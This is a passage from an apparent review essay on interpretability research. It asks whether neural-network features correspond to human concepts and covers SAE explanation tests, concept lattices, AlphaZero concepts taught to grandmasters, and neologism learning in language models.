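There are good practical reasons for such rules. People need explanations they can remember and use, and a list of twenty unrelated things is little help in monitoring a model. Hewitt and colleagues point out that successful words are neither so precise that they rarely apply nor so general that they convey almost nothing. It also makes sense not to train a model on explanations that are mostly wrong. The instructions also allow roles outside everyday categories. One of their examples of a good, concrete role is the colon before a particular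 command in the programming language Dart, which is something few people have a word for.

But the filter affects what the results mean, because Meng and colleagues applied it to their test sets as well as their training data. Their best model's explanations agreed with the website's for 52% to 81% of latents, depending on the test set, but all of these latents had already passed as coherent. In the SAE they inspected by hand, more than three quarters of latents seemed incoherent. The results don't show what the model writes about incoherent latents, and a model that has seen only tidy explanations may well produce tidy ones for these latents too. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the website's explanations are not established ground truth, and that agreement with them doesn't prove an explanation correct.

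Separate scores for accuracy and usability would be clearer than a single score, which can't show whether an explanation failed because it was wrong or because the feature is awkward to describe. The explanation "cat faces and the fronts of cars" would then score high on accuracy and lower on usability, and readers could decide which matters for their purpose.

A deeper objection is that a feature may look like a mixture of unrelated concepts only because we don't know the concept that unites them. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cautiously defines polysemantic neurons as ones that "seem to fire" on several unrelated concepts. In the discussion of the post, one participant agrees that "the concept may not be one you understand" and gives the example of entropy, which we infer to model the world better rather than observe directly. A feature that responded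 to melting ice, shuffled cards and spreading smoke would look like a mixture to someone who had never heard of entropy. A judge following the rubric might reject it, although physicists would consider it an unusually deep category.

Another forum post, *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?*, criticises researchers for often defining features in a human-centred way, as if networks had to divide up the world as people do. It mentions an alternative definition from Chris Olah's team at Anthropic, in which a feature is something a large enough network would dedicate a neuron to. This definition doesn't refer to people, but as the post says, it doesn't specify what such a network would dedicate a neuron to. We can't use it to determine whether a particular odd-looking feature is a coherent category or a mixture.

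According to a textbook chapter called *Features*, researchers tested whether the neuron for cats and cars was detecting an abstract quality such as curvedness or sleekness. They concluded that it wasn't, because it didn't respond to curved things like snakes and ferrets. This rules out one shared property, but there could be another that nobody has thought of. That possibility isn't a reason to believe in one, though, since any list of things could share an unknown property. Someone who thinks the network treats cats and cars as one category should be able to predict which other inputs will activate the neuron, and then check.

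## How can a feature be tested without a human category?

People can often predict which inputs will activate a feature without having a word for what those inputs share, and researchers can test these predictions directly. They can also record what a feature changes in a model's output, or which inputs it groups together. In principle, none of these tests requires an agreed concept name, but human categories can still affect the results through the choice of inputs, the people who judge those inputs and the words used to describe the effects.

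### Predicting from examples

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people nine pictures that strongly activated a unit in an image model and nine that activated it weakly. Participants chose which of two new pictures they thought would activate the unit more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

The study covered 767 units in nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses, about 76,000 of which passed its quality checks. Participants were right about 80% of the time. The newer and larger models did no better than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. Synthetic pictures designed to strongly activate a unit helped people less than photographs did.

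The 80% comes from an easy version of the task, in which the two new pictures were among those that activated the unit most and least in the whole dataset. For two models, Zimmermann and colleagues also tried less extreme pictures. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile of activations, and with synthetic examples it fell close to chance. Participants had apparently learned what a unit's extremes look like but much less about the rest of its range. The drop may exaggerate how little they learned, because the pictures came from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of roughly equal size. If a unit responds only to harps, about 0.1% of the pictures will contain one, so a picture at the 99th percentile probably won't.

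Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) used the same task in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* to compare neurons with learned directions in activation space. They ran three experiments with 481 participants, 392 of whom completed the task successfully. For each neuron, they took the 300 pictures that activated it most, learned ten directions from the layer's activations on those pictures, and tested the direction that was most often the strongest.

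| Experiment | Network | Correct for neurons | Correct for learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original task | ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| 2. Matched categories | ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| 3. Matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People can solve the original task by sorting pictures into familiar kinds. If a feature responds to fish scales, the strongly activating pictures will show fish and the weakly activating ones may show dogs. A participant can then match a fish with the other fish without noticing the scales. For Experiments 2 and 3, Colin and colleagues therefore looked for weakly activating pictures with the same ImageNet labels as the strongly activating ones. Where they found too few, they accepted pictures from the same broader category in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning.

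After looking through the trials, the researchers judged that they had only partly succeeded in keeping human categories out of the test. Their method also relied on a human taxonomy. Accuracy for the learned directions didn't fall in experiment 2, so either people had rarely used human categories as a shortcut or they could still do so.

### Answering by elimination

People can also answer correctly by working out what a feature doesn't respond to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced the nine strongly activating pictures with nine from the middle of the feature's range, which give almost no information about what activates it, so participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a more recent kind of image model, presumably by rejecting the picture that resembled the weakly activating ones.

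This makes it harder to compare models. Zimmermann and colleagues had found 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline of 60%, and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its baseline of 53.6%, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the order reverses. But that depends on how one corrects for the baselines. If people use elimination only when they don't recognise the feature, then they recognised it in (83 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 57.5% of trials for ResNet-50 and (80 − 53.6) / (100 − 53.6) = 56.9% for ViT-B/32, which is nearly a tie.

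*Capability ≠ Interpretability* also introduces a task with no second picture to eliminate. Participants see pictures that strongly activate a feature, with heatmaps of the active regions, and then click on a new picture where they expect the feature to be active. Let p be the share of the new picture's pixels that are no more active than the clicked one, and let m be the same share for a pixel of average activation. The score is:

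- 0.5 · p / m, if p is below m
- 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

If m is 0.8, a click with a p of 0.9 scores 0.75. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but completely random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5·m, which is 0.35 here. So a score slightly below 0.5 could still reflect some understanding.

Of the six models whose SAE latents were tested, one trained on pictures with class labels had a median score of 0.86. Four models of similar size that had learned from captions or from pictures alone had medians between 0.71 and 0.80. Scores also tended to be higher for models that matched human judgements of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider than like grass. The correlation was 0.84 on one set of these judgements and 0.71 on another, where it was not significant. Matching human judgements of fine visual differences didn't predict the scores.

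Six models are too few to be sure, but this is what we'd expect if people find a feature by fitting it to categories they already have. If so, a low score may mean either that the feature is incoherent or that it responds to something people don't readily see. How well participants think they understand a feature doesn't help us tell which is true. When they described features in words, they were most confident about those of DINOv2, which had the lowest score on the clicking task.

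*Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) uses another variant, in which people see 24 pictures from one end of a feature's range and choose which of two further sets of 24 matches them. A single odd picture therefore affects the answer less, but people still have to see the similarity.

### Strong and weak activations

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, devised a similar test for text. The judge reads five short passages, four of which activate an SAE latent about equally strongly, and has to find the one that doesn't. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents of a small language model and were right 65% of the time, and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. About one latent in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with theirs at about 0.84,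 so a language model can replace a person, at least for ranking latents.

They then changed the task to test whether activation strength is meaningful. All five passages now activated the latent, but one came from a different tenth of the latent's activations, ranked by strength, than the other four. If a latent only detects whether something is present, its strong and weak passages should look alike and accuracy should stay near chance (20%). If its strength measures a degree, such as how cheerful a passage is, a weak passage among strong ones should be as easy to spot as a strong one among weak ones.

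Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weakest passages from among the strongest 51% of the time, but picked out strong ones from among weak ones only about 13% of the time. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents can't be both all-or-none and about one thing, but they also see no clear evidence that latents are pure scales.

The lopsided result resembles typicality. Rosch and Mervis found that typical members of a category have much more in common than atypical ones, so a wheelbarrow would stand out among cars and trucks, but a car wouldn't stand out among a wheelbarrow, a blimp and other odd vehicles. Noise would give the same pattern, though, because a strong passage is also hard to pick out from four weak ones that have nothing in common. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether the weak passages are poor examples of whatever the strong ones share.

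### Changing a feature and observing the output

Researchers can also look at what a feature does to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* describes two ways to find the tokens that a feature promotes. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for every token. This takes only one calculation, but it isn't a causal test because it doesn't change anything in the model. The second sets the feature to a high value while the model runs on 32 random prompts, and records the average change in each token's score.

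A feature's effects on a model's output can add to what its activating inputs show. One feature activates on passages about business and competition and makes words about war more likely, which together suggest that it is about trade wars and bidding wars. Researchers compared input and output descriptions by hand for 100 SAE latents whose descriptions had passed both input and output tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 latents and unrelated for 13. For 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for the other 23, the output description was more general.

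To test a description, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two randomly chosen features. Another language model read the description and picked which of the three sets of texts it fit, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Accuracy reached about 66% for features of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, but only 45% to 50% for features inside the layers that contain the neurons.

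Looking at outputs can also help with latents that never activate on a large dataset and so have no examples to examine. The researchers built up to 1,600 prompts for each such latent from the tokens it promotes or suppresses. Of these latents, 62% in the residual stream and 9.1% inside the layers activated on at least one of their prompts. With so many attempts, some successes may be luck. Running each latent's prompts on the other latents would help estimate how many.

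Describing the effects still involves human categories. Here one language model turned the list of tokens into a phrase, and another judged whether texts fitted the phrase. The tokens are also pieces of human writing. According to the paper, its methods may struggle with features that words don't naturally express, such as those that track position in a text.

However, a researcher could test the score changes without describing them, by measuring them on half of the prompts and checking how well they predict the changes on the other half. A close match would show that the feature has a consistent effect, even if nobody could say what the promoted tokens have in common, but it wouldn't show what the effect is for.

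### Checking a hypothesis on new pictures

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, argue that a description based on activating pictures is only a hypothesis, and that researchers should test it on new ones. Their method has three steps:

1. **Select.** Keep a neuron only if its activation at the 99th percentile is more than ten times its median activation. Take the 20 pictures that activate it most.
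2. **Hypothesize.** Crop the most active region from each picture and group similar crops. For each group, use an image-text model to choose the two best-fitting concepts from a fixed list, such as 3,000 common words.
3. **Verify.** Have an image generator draw each concept. Measure the activation rate, which is the share of these new pictures that activate the neuron more than 99% of ordinary pictures do.

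One neuron's top pictures suggested that it responded to both a curly, dense coat and small, round whiskers. Its activation rate was 98% for the coat but 26% for the whiskers, so the check showed that the whiskers were a plausible but mistaken reading of the original pictures.

In ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, the best of the older methods. Part of this gap arises because Ji and colleagues discard every hypothesis that scores below the initial average and then average the rest, which is bound to raise the result. Without the third step, their method scores 73%. The first step may also help by removing neurons that have no clear preference. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the check removes bad explanations than that the method produces better ones.

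The activation rate is a form of precision, so an explanation that is too narrow can still get a perfect score. The cut-off also counts a moderate response to a poor example as no response. An image generator prompted for a bird will probably draw something like a robin, so the test may never include a penguin.

Human categories enter this test twice, because the hypotheses come from a list of words and the generator has to interpret them. The generator also causes problems when its pictures look unlike a network's usual inputs. The average activation rate was 75% for a network trained on satellite images and 84% for one trained on ordinary scenes.

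In all of these experiments, Ji and colleagues changed the picture but not the neuron, so they learned what activates the neuron but not what it does. They also switched off one ResNet-50 neuron that responds to cats' eyes, and the network got worse mainly at recognising various kinds of cats. This is direct evidence that the neuron has an effect, but they measured the effect as accuracy on ImageNet's classes, which could miss any contribution the neuron makes to something that isn't a class.

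### Describing a feature by the inputs it groups

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, do without descriptions by treating a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies. Both human concepts and machine features are sharp sets in their framework. An input is either in a human concept or not, and an SAE latent's set contains every input on which its activation is above zero. They distinguish three ways in which a latent, or several latents that must all be active together, can match a human concept:

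- **Detection:** the latents are active on every input that has the concept, and perhaps on others.
- **Separation:** they are active on every input that has the concept and on no other input in the data.
- **Approximation:** their boundary also fits the concept, within a stated error, in parts of activation space that the data don't reach.

In the six-picture example from the start, a feature active on the two dogs and the cat detects "dog", "cat" and "pet", but it separates only "pet". Whether it also approximates "pet" depends on activations that none of the six pictures produces.

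Geometry limits which concepts the latents can separate. In a standard SAE, a latent is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Suppose only temperature varies. One latent can separate "hot", but not "lukewarm", because there are non-members on both sides of it. Two latents can separate "lukewarm" if one is active above 20 degrees and the other below 40, because both are active only between 20 and 40. But no combination of latents that must all be active can separate "cold or hot" from "lukewarm". For a finite set of inputs, Zhang and colleagues prove that such a combination can separate a concept exactly when no non-member lies inside the smallest convex region containing all the members.

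A latent that looks like a mixture can be useful as one boundary of a clear group. In simulated data, the best single latent identified a concept surrounded by others with an F1-score of 0.41, while seven latents together scored 0.89.

### Concept lattices

We can find the groups that a set of latents can distinguish by starting with any inputs, finding every latent that is active on all of them, and then collecting every input on which all those latents are active. This is the smallest group the latents can distinguish that contains the original inputs. All such groups, ordered by which contains which, form a concept lattice.

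Suppose latent X is active on a robin, a penguin and a trout, Y on the robin and the penguin, and Z on the penguin and the trout. None is active on a shovel. If we start with the robin, we find X and Y, which are both active on the penguin too. These latents therefore can't mark off the robin by itself. The full lattice has five groups:

| Group | Latents active on the whole group |
|---|---|
| Robin, penguin, trout, shovel | None |
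| Robin, penguin, trout | X |
| Robin, penguin | X and Y |
| Penguin, trout | X and Z |
| Penguin | X, Y and Z |

The penguin belongs to two groups, neither of which contains the other, so the groups don't form a simple tree. We might call the penguin and the trout "swimmers", but the procedure finds that group whether or not we have a word for it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that whether a feature mixes concepts depends on the chosen human vocabulary. On their account, the neuron that responds to cats and cars has a single concept that people have no name for. Their definition implies this, but it also implies that a feature active on randomly chosen inputs has a single concept. We'd still need tests like those with new pictures and passages to find out whether a group of inputs is coherent.

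They compared lattice groups with human categories using 36 SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B. The human categories were the first letters of tokens, which nest exactly, since everything that begins with "st" also begins with "s". Among the latents active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with a given letter, they chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall. Only 5% of the chosen latents roughly matched their letter. Those for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", as if they tracked a "b" near the start of a token. Of 58,104 pairs of nested categories, 0.8% stayed properly nested. Fuzziness in the human categories can't explain these mismatches, because there are no borderline cases of beginning with "s".

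Without using the letter labels, Zhang and colleagues found, for each latent, the smallest other latent that covered at least 70% of its tokens. When this second latent covered less than 1% of all tokens, 70% of the pairs consisted of a narrower and a broader category, such as CNN and news media. But for 87% of latents, the second latent was less specific than that, so only a small part of the hierarchy is this orderly. Recognising that CNN belongs under news media also depends on human categories.

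Nesting can appear even when the data contain no hierarchy. In a simulation where concepts overlapped but none was a kind of another, the regions for inner concepts covered 92% to 95% of their outer neighbours, while the outer regions covered 70% to 73% of the inner ones. Nesting is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the smaller group as a kind of the larger.

The lattice also depends on the inputs. If we remove the trout from the example, the group of swimmers disappears, and X and Y become indistinguishable. People built ImageNet by searching for pictures of named classes, so it may contain few of the inputs that would reveal an unnamed group.

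Cutting activations at zero also hides any graded structure. In the earlier example of eight household items, it puts the chair and the bicycle in the same set, though feature A responded to the chair with 10 and to the bicycle with 1. A researcher could instead use several cuts, treating "above 0", "above 3" and "above 6" as separate features and building the lattice from those. Feature A would then produce three nested groups: the chair, table and bookcase above 6; those three plus the lamp and rug above 3; and all of these plus the clock and bicycle above 0. Feature B, which is all-or-none, would produce the same group of four items at every level. The lattice would show that A is graded and B is not, without anyone deciding whether a lamp is furniture.

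## How can people learn a machine concept they lack?

Anyone can see what a penguin and a trout have in common once someone puts them together, but other machine concepts may take much more effort to learn, and some may be beyond us. Hewitt and colleagues represent human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, H and M. Shared concepts are in H ∩ M, those only people have are in H − M, and those only machines have are in M − H. A researcher who scores features against human categories can find only shared concepts.

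Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. They expect even concepts that look shared to differ on closer inspection, as the sentiment neuron did. Taken strictly, this would mean that people and machines share no concepts. It seems more useful to treat overlap as a matter of degree and to call a concept shared if a human word predicts the machine feature well enough for the purpose.

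### Ways of lacking a concept

People can lack a word without lacking the concept. English has no single word for the Dutch "gezelligheid", which Hewitt and colleagues explain as warmth and cosiness in a social setting, sometimes with friendship. Most English speakers know the feeling, so they will understand the explanation at once.

In other cases, nobody has formed the concept yet. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game surprised experts. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move reflected a general pattern that human players hadn't thought of. A single move is weak evidence for this, because AlphaGo also searched through many possible continuations and might have found the move by calculation.

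Some concepts may be impossible for people to form. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that people will ever be able to reason about adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model fail. But it is hard to show that people can't learn a concept, since a better teacher or more time might have helped. Whether a concept can be learned also depends on the learner. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky described a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help, and a chess concept could be inside a grandmaster's zone but far outside a beginner's.

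### Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in M − H and tried to teach them to some of the world's best chess players. They released a first version of the study in 2023 as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search procedure uses the network to explore continuations.

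Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction v in the network's activation space. They looked for such directions in four steps:

1. Collect positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program disagree about the best move. The versions differ by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, which means that the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker. These positions should involve ideas that AlphaZero acquired late in training.
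2. For each position, compare the continuation AlphaZero prefers with worse ones from its search. Find a direction v, with most of its entries at zero, that satisfies v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t. Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations after t moves of the preferred and the worse continuation.
3. Keep v only if another network can learn from examples of it.
4. Keep v only if it fits AlphaZero's games better than human games.

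If v stood for "active pieces", for instance, the inequality would mean that the pieces are at least as active throughout the preferred continuation as in the worse one. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by preventing something.

In the third step, they gathered other positions that satisfy the same inequalities and used them as examples of the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of these examples. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. A second student, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less. This step removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

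In the fourth step, they tried to rebuild each v from the main directions in the network's activations, using grandmasters' games for one attempt and AlphaZero's own games for the other. They kept v if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error no matter how many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original ones.

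The last step measures novelty against the games people have played, which don't fully reflect what people know. Grandmasters may understand an idea well but seldom use it, perhaps because it is too risky against a human opponent.

In one puzzle for a surviving concept, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's king. It then retreats the bishop to the square a grandmaster had chosen immediately. The weakness matters several moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still has the better position. Each idea is familiar by itself, but the combination goes against the usual advice to protect valuable pieces.

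### Teaching four grandmasters

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each looked for the best continuation in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to these puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept, or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

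| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because scores change by whole puzzles, and with this pattern of gains and losses the standard error can't be much below 0.3. The gain would still be statistically significant if the true standard error is close to 0.3. A cruder check gives weaker evidence of a gain. If each of the ten concepts whose scores changed had been equally likely to go up or down, at least eight would have gone up about 5% of the time.

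Even if the improvement is real, it may not come from learning the particular concepts. The grandmasters could have learned from any set of surprising solutions that AlphaZero tends to play quiet, counterintuitive moves, and then looked for such moves in the new puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely search for non-obvious ideas. A comparison group that studied solutions to unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped to test this. Schut and colleagues did make this comparison for the student network, which also got better at random positions after training on a single concept. We should therefore expect some general improvement in people too.

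The researchers call their study a proof of concept, which seems right. It provides fairly good evidence that top players can get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves from a handful of examples, but much weaker evidence that they learned the 13 concepts, or even eight of them.

One grandmaster improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on the concept with the bishop and the queen. Schut and colleagues describe this concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, but they admit that it isn't immediately clear what the examples have in common. So a person may be able to start using a machine concept before anyone can say what it is.

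### Adding a word to a language model

Chess players can learn from puzzles because each puzzle has a solution to check against. For language models, Hewitt and colleagues propose neologisms, new words that people and models can both use.

A language model stores an embedding for each token in its vocabulary. In neologism learning, a researcher adds a new token and puts it in prompts such as "Give me a ~ answer", where ~ stands for the new token. Each prompt comes with one response that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Training adjusts only the new token's embedding, to make the first response more likely relative to the second, so the model behaves exactly as it did before when a prompt doesn't contain the token.

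Hewitt and colleagues tried this with Gemma, a small model from Google. None of Gemma's responses to their test questions were the right length when they asked for 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. When they replaced "ensure" in the instruction with a new word trained on responses of the right length, many more responses fell within the requested range.

Another new word stood for diversity. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied, although the data used to train the word had nothing to do with guessing numbers.

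Length and diversity are human concepts, so in the first two examples people were teaching the machine. In the third, people learn from the machine. Gemma wrote several responses to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained a new word on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The word should then mean "good" by Gemma's standards. When they asked for an extremely "good" tiramisu recipe, the answer was effusive and richly worded. When they asked for an extremely "not good" one, Gemma refused. On average, Gemma scored the "good" responses 3.8 out of 5 and the "not good" ones 3.2.

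This is a small difference. The word revealed that Gemma favors effusive answers and disfavors refusals. The experiment shows how a new word can help people investigate a machine's standard, but this standard was not hard to understand or to describe in plain English.

### Checking a model's account of its own word

A researcher can also ask the model what the new word means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts in a newer Gemma model. The model was given no definitions of these words, but it could often describe them. For a word trained on incorrect answers, it wrote that such answers show "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

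A description like this could be made up, so they check it by plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in the prompt with the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes in the same way. The result is the share of the gap closed:

(score with the description − ordinary score) / (score of the training examples − ordinary score)

For the longer descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, summarise the answers as an instruction. They also asked for one-word synonyms.

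| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A high score shows that a description has the right effect, but not that it has the right meaning. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, so it produced more wrongness than the training examples. It is an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters and to misspell things. Such replies are wrong, but someone who read the description would form an idea different from "incorrect answers". A better check would also measure things the concept shouldn't affect, such as fluency.

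A good description also doesn't have to come from what the model has learned about its word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect that Gemini may have detected Gemma's overuse of "like" in its answers to the questionnaire. Gemini would then have been describing a pattern in the answers, as a human reader might.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for synonyms that work on models but make no sense to people. In an informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a new word trained to produce single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no exposure to the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

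The wording of the request can't explain all of this effect, because asking for "a record answer" in the main experiment did not shorten responses. But some other odd synonyms seem to come from how the embeddings were initialized rather than from an alien concept. The embeddings for four of the concepts, including frequent use of "like", started as copies of the embedding for "single". Gemma's synonyms for the "like" word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and they had almost no effect on how often it used "like".

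One new word in the study stands for responses that a stronger Gemini model finds more probable than a reference response. We can define this concept exactly, but few people could recognise an example by reading it. With the new word in its prompt, Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Gemma therefore learned another model's standard. Plug-in evaluation can't show whether a person could learn it too, because it only tests how words affect models.

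### Could a long description do the same job?

Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that we already have all the words we need. We often extend our knowledge by combining familiar ideas in a longer description, and it's hard to see how we could understand something we can't describe.

They agree that any concept may be describable, but argue that the description could be too cumbersome to use. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument for naming a concept that people already understand and often need to mention, but it gives no reason to think that a new word helps people understand a concept they lack. The grandmasters had neither a word nor a description, and whatever they learned came from examples.

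The table above offers some support for the objection. For five of the seven concepts, the long description worked about as well as the new word or better. But all seven were human concepts with ordinary names, so we can infer little from them about concepts in M − H.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) scores explanations of a chess program's moves by how well their ideas separate favourable from unfavourable positions. Explanations by eight language models often relied on surface observations instead of ideas that carry over to other positions. The paper also introduces a method for finding reusable ideas and using them to explain moves in ordinary language. However, the score doesn't measure whether an explanation matches the program's reasoning, so a player could learn something useful from the explanation without learning the machine's concept.

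### Will models converge on human concepts anyway?

Another objection is that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself. Language models have gone from barely coherent paragraphs to poetry and working code, so larger models may come to share all our concepts. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap may have narrowed as machines approached human ability, but that superhuman machines will probably widen it again.

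The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, is that as models grow, their representations become more alike and approach a shared model of reality, even when some are trained on images and others on text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that common similarity measures exaggerate this trend. Wider layers produce higher scores even for unrelated networks, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match.

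To correct for this, they shuffle one network's inputs so that they no longer correspond to the other's, and recalculate the score many times. They count a real score only to the extent that it exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. After this correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappears. The networks still match in which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours, but not in how far apart those inputs are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes even this reading, arguing that such comparisons mix up the scale of the structure with the kind of relation measured.

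Agreement between models wouldn't show that they share our concepts, since they could all converge on concepts people lack. Direct comparisons with people have mixed results. According to *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), larger language models and those trained to follow instructions represent concepts more like people do. More training text also helps, but the correlation is modest (0.33). *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) finds that scale brings models closer to people on some aspects of time and perception, but has less effect on emotion, agency and social inference.

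In chess, we can study models that exceed ordinary human ability. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the representations of AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game. So many of the concepts that humans and machines share (H ∩ M) can arise without imitation. But Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, report that the early layers of a grandmaster-strength model encode concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, while deeper layers encode them with only 50% to 65%. This drop doesn't prove that alien concepts have replaced the human ones, because the deeper layers may hold the human concepts in a form that is harder to read out. But it is evidence against the idea that a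 model's concepts simply become more human as its play improves.

People can also close the gap by learning machine concepts. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that human Go players have improved since AlphaGo by breaking away from traditional strategies.

### Passing a machine's discovery from person to person

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, studied how such learning spreads. Their 1,155 participants made ten moves through a network of linked points, and each link added to or subtracted from their score. Players who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000, while those who first accepted three losses of 50 could reach links worth 400 each and earn up to 2,650. A small neural network found this second strategy in about five minutes of training.

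Participants formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. From the second generation on, people could choose a player from the previous generation and study that player's moves. In the 15 populations with only people, one of the 600 participants discovered the strategy. In the other 15, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. People in all 15 picked up the strategy, and in nine, some people still used it in every later generation, after the machines had gone.

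Every network was new to the player, so copying moves wasn't enough. Between 30% and 50% of people in each later generation of the mixed populations also described the strategy in writing, compared with almost nobody in the other populations. People rarely form this concept by themselves, but they can easily put it into existing words, such as "take the losses first".

In pilot experiments, strategies that required long and exact sequences of moves were too complex for people to learn and pass on. People might still be able to form these concepts with more time. Participants in the main study typically finished in about 14 minutes, and chess players spend years learning long sequences.

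### Will a learned machine concept become fuzzy?

A machine concept that many people use will probably have better and worse examples, as Rosch and Mervis's artificial categories did. Learners who see different examples may also draw the boundary in different places. We can't tell from the grandmaster study whether this happens, because each player studied a different set of concepts.

Suppose researchers name a feature "blick" and teach the word to a hundred people. If the learners disagree about an input, the feature's response can settle who is right, whereas there is no similar way to settle whether a lamp is furniture. This holds only while people treat the feature's response as the standard. If they gradually start using "blick" for something simpler and easier to remember, the word will have its own human meaning and may become a poor explanation of the feature.

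A researcher could test whether people have learned "blick" by asking them to predict how strongly the feature will respond to new inputs, including ones that activate it weakly. Testing only inputs that activate it strongly would not show whether people had learned how its response varies by degree. A control group should study examples of a different feature before taking the same test, so that the researcher can subtract any general improvement at the task.

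Transfer to unfamiliar material is a harder test. People who learned "blick" from photographs could try to apply it to drawings, and the researcher would have to run the same drawings through the network. If people confidently apply the word to drawings that the feature doesn't respond to, they have learned a neighbouring human concept instead of the machine's.

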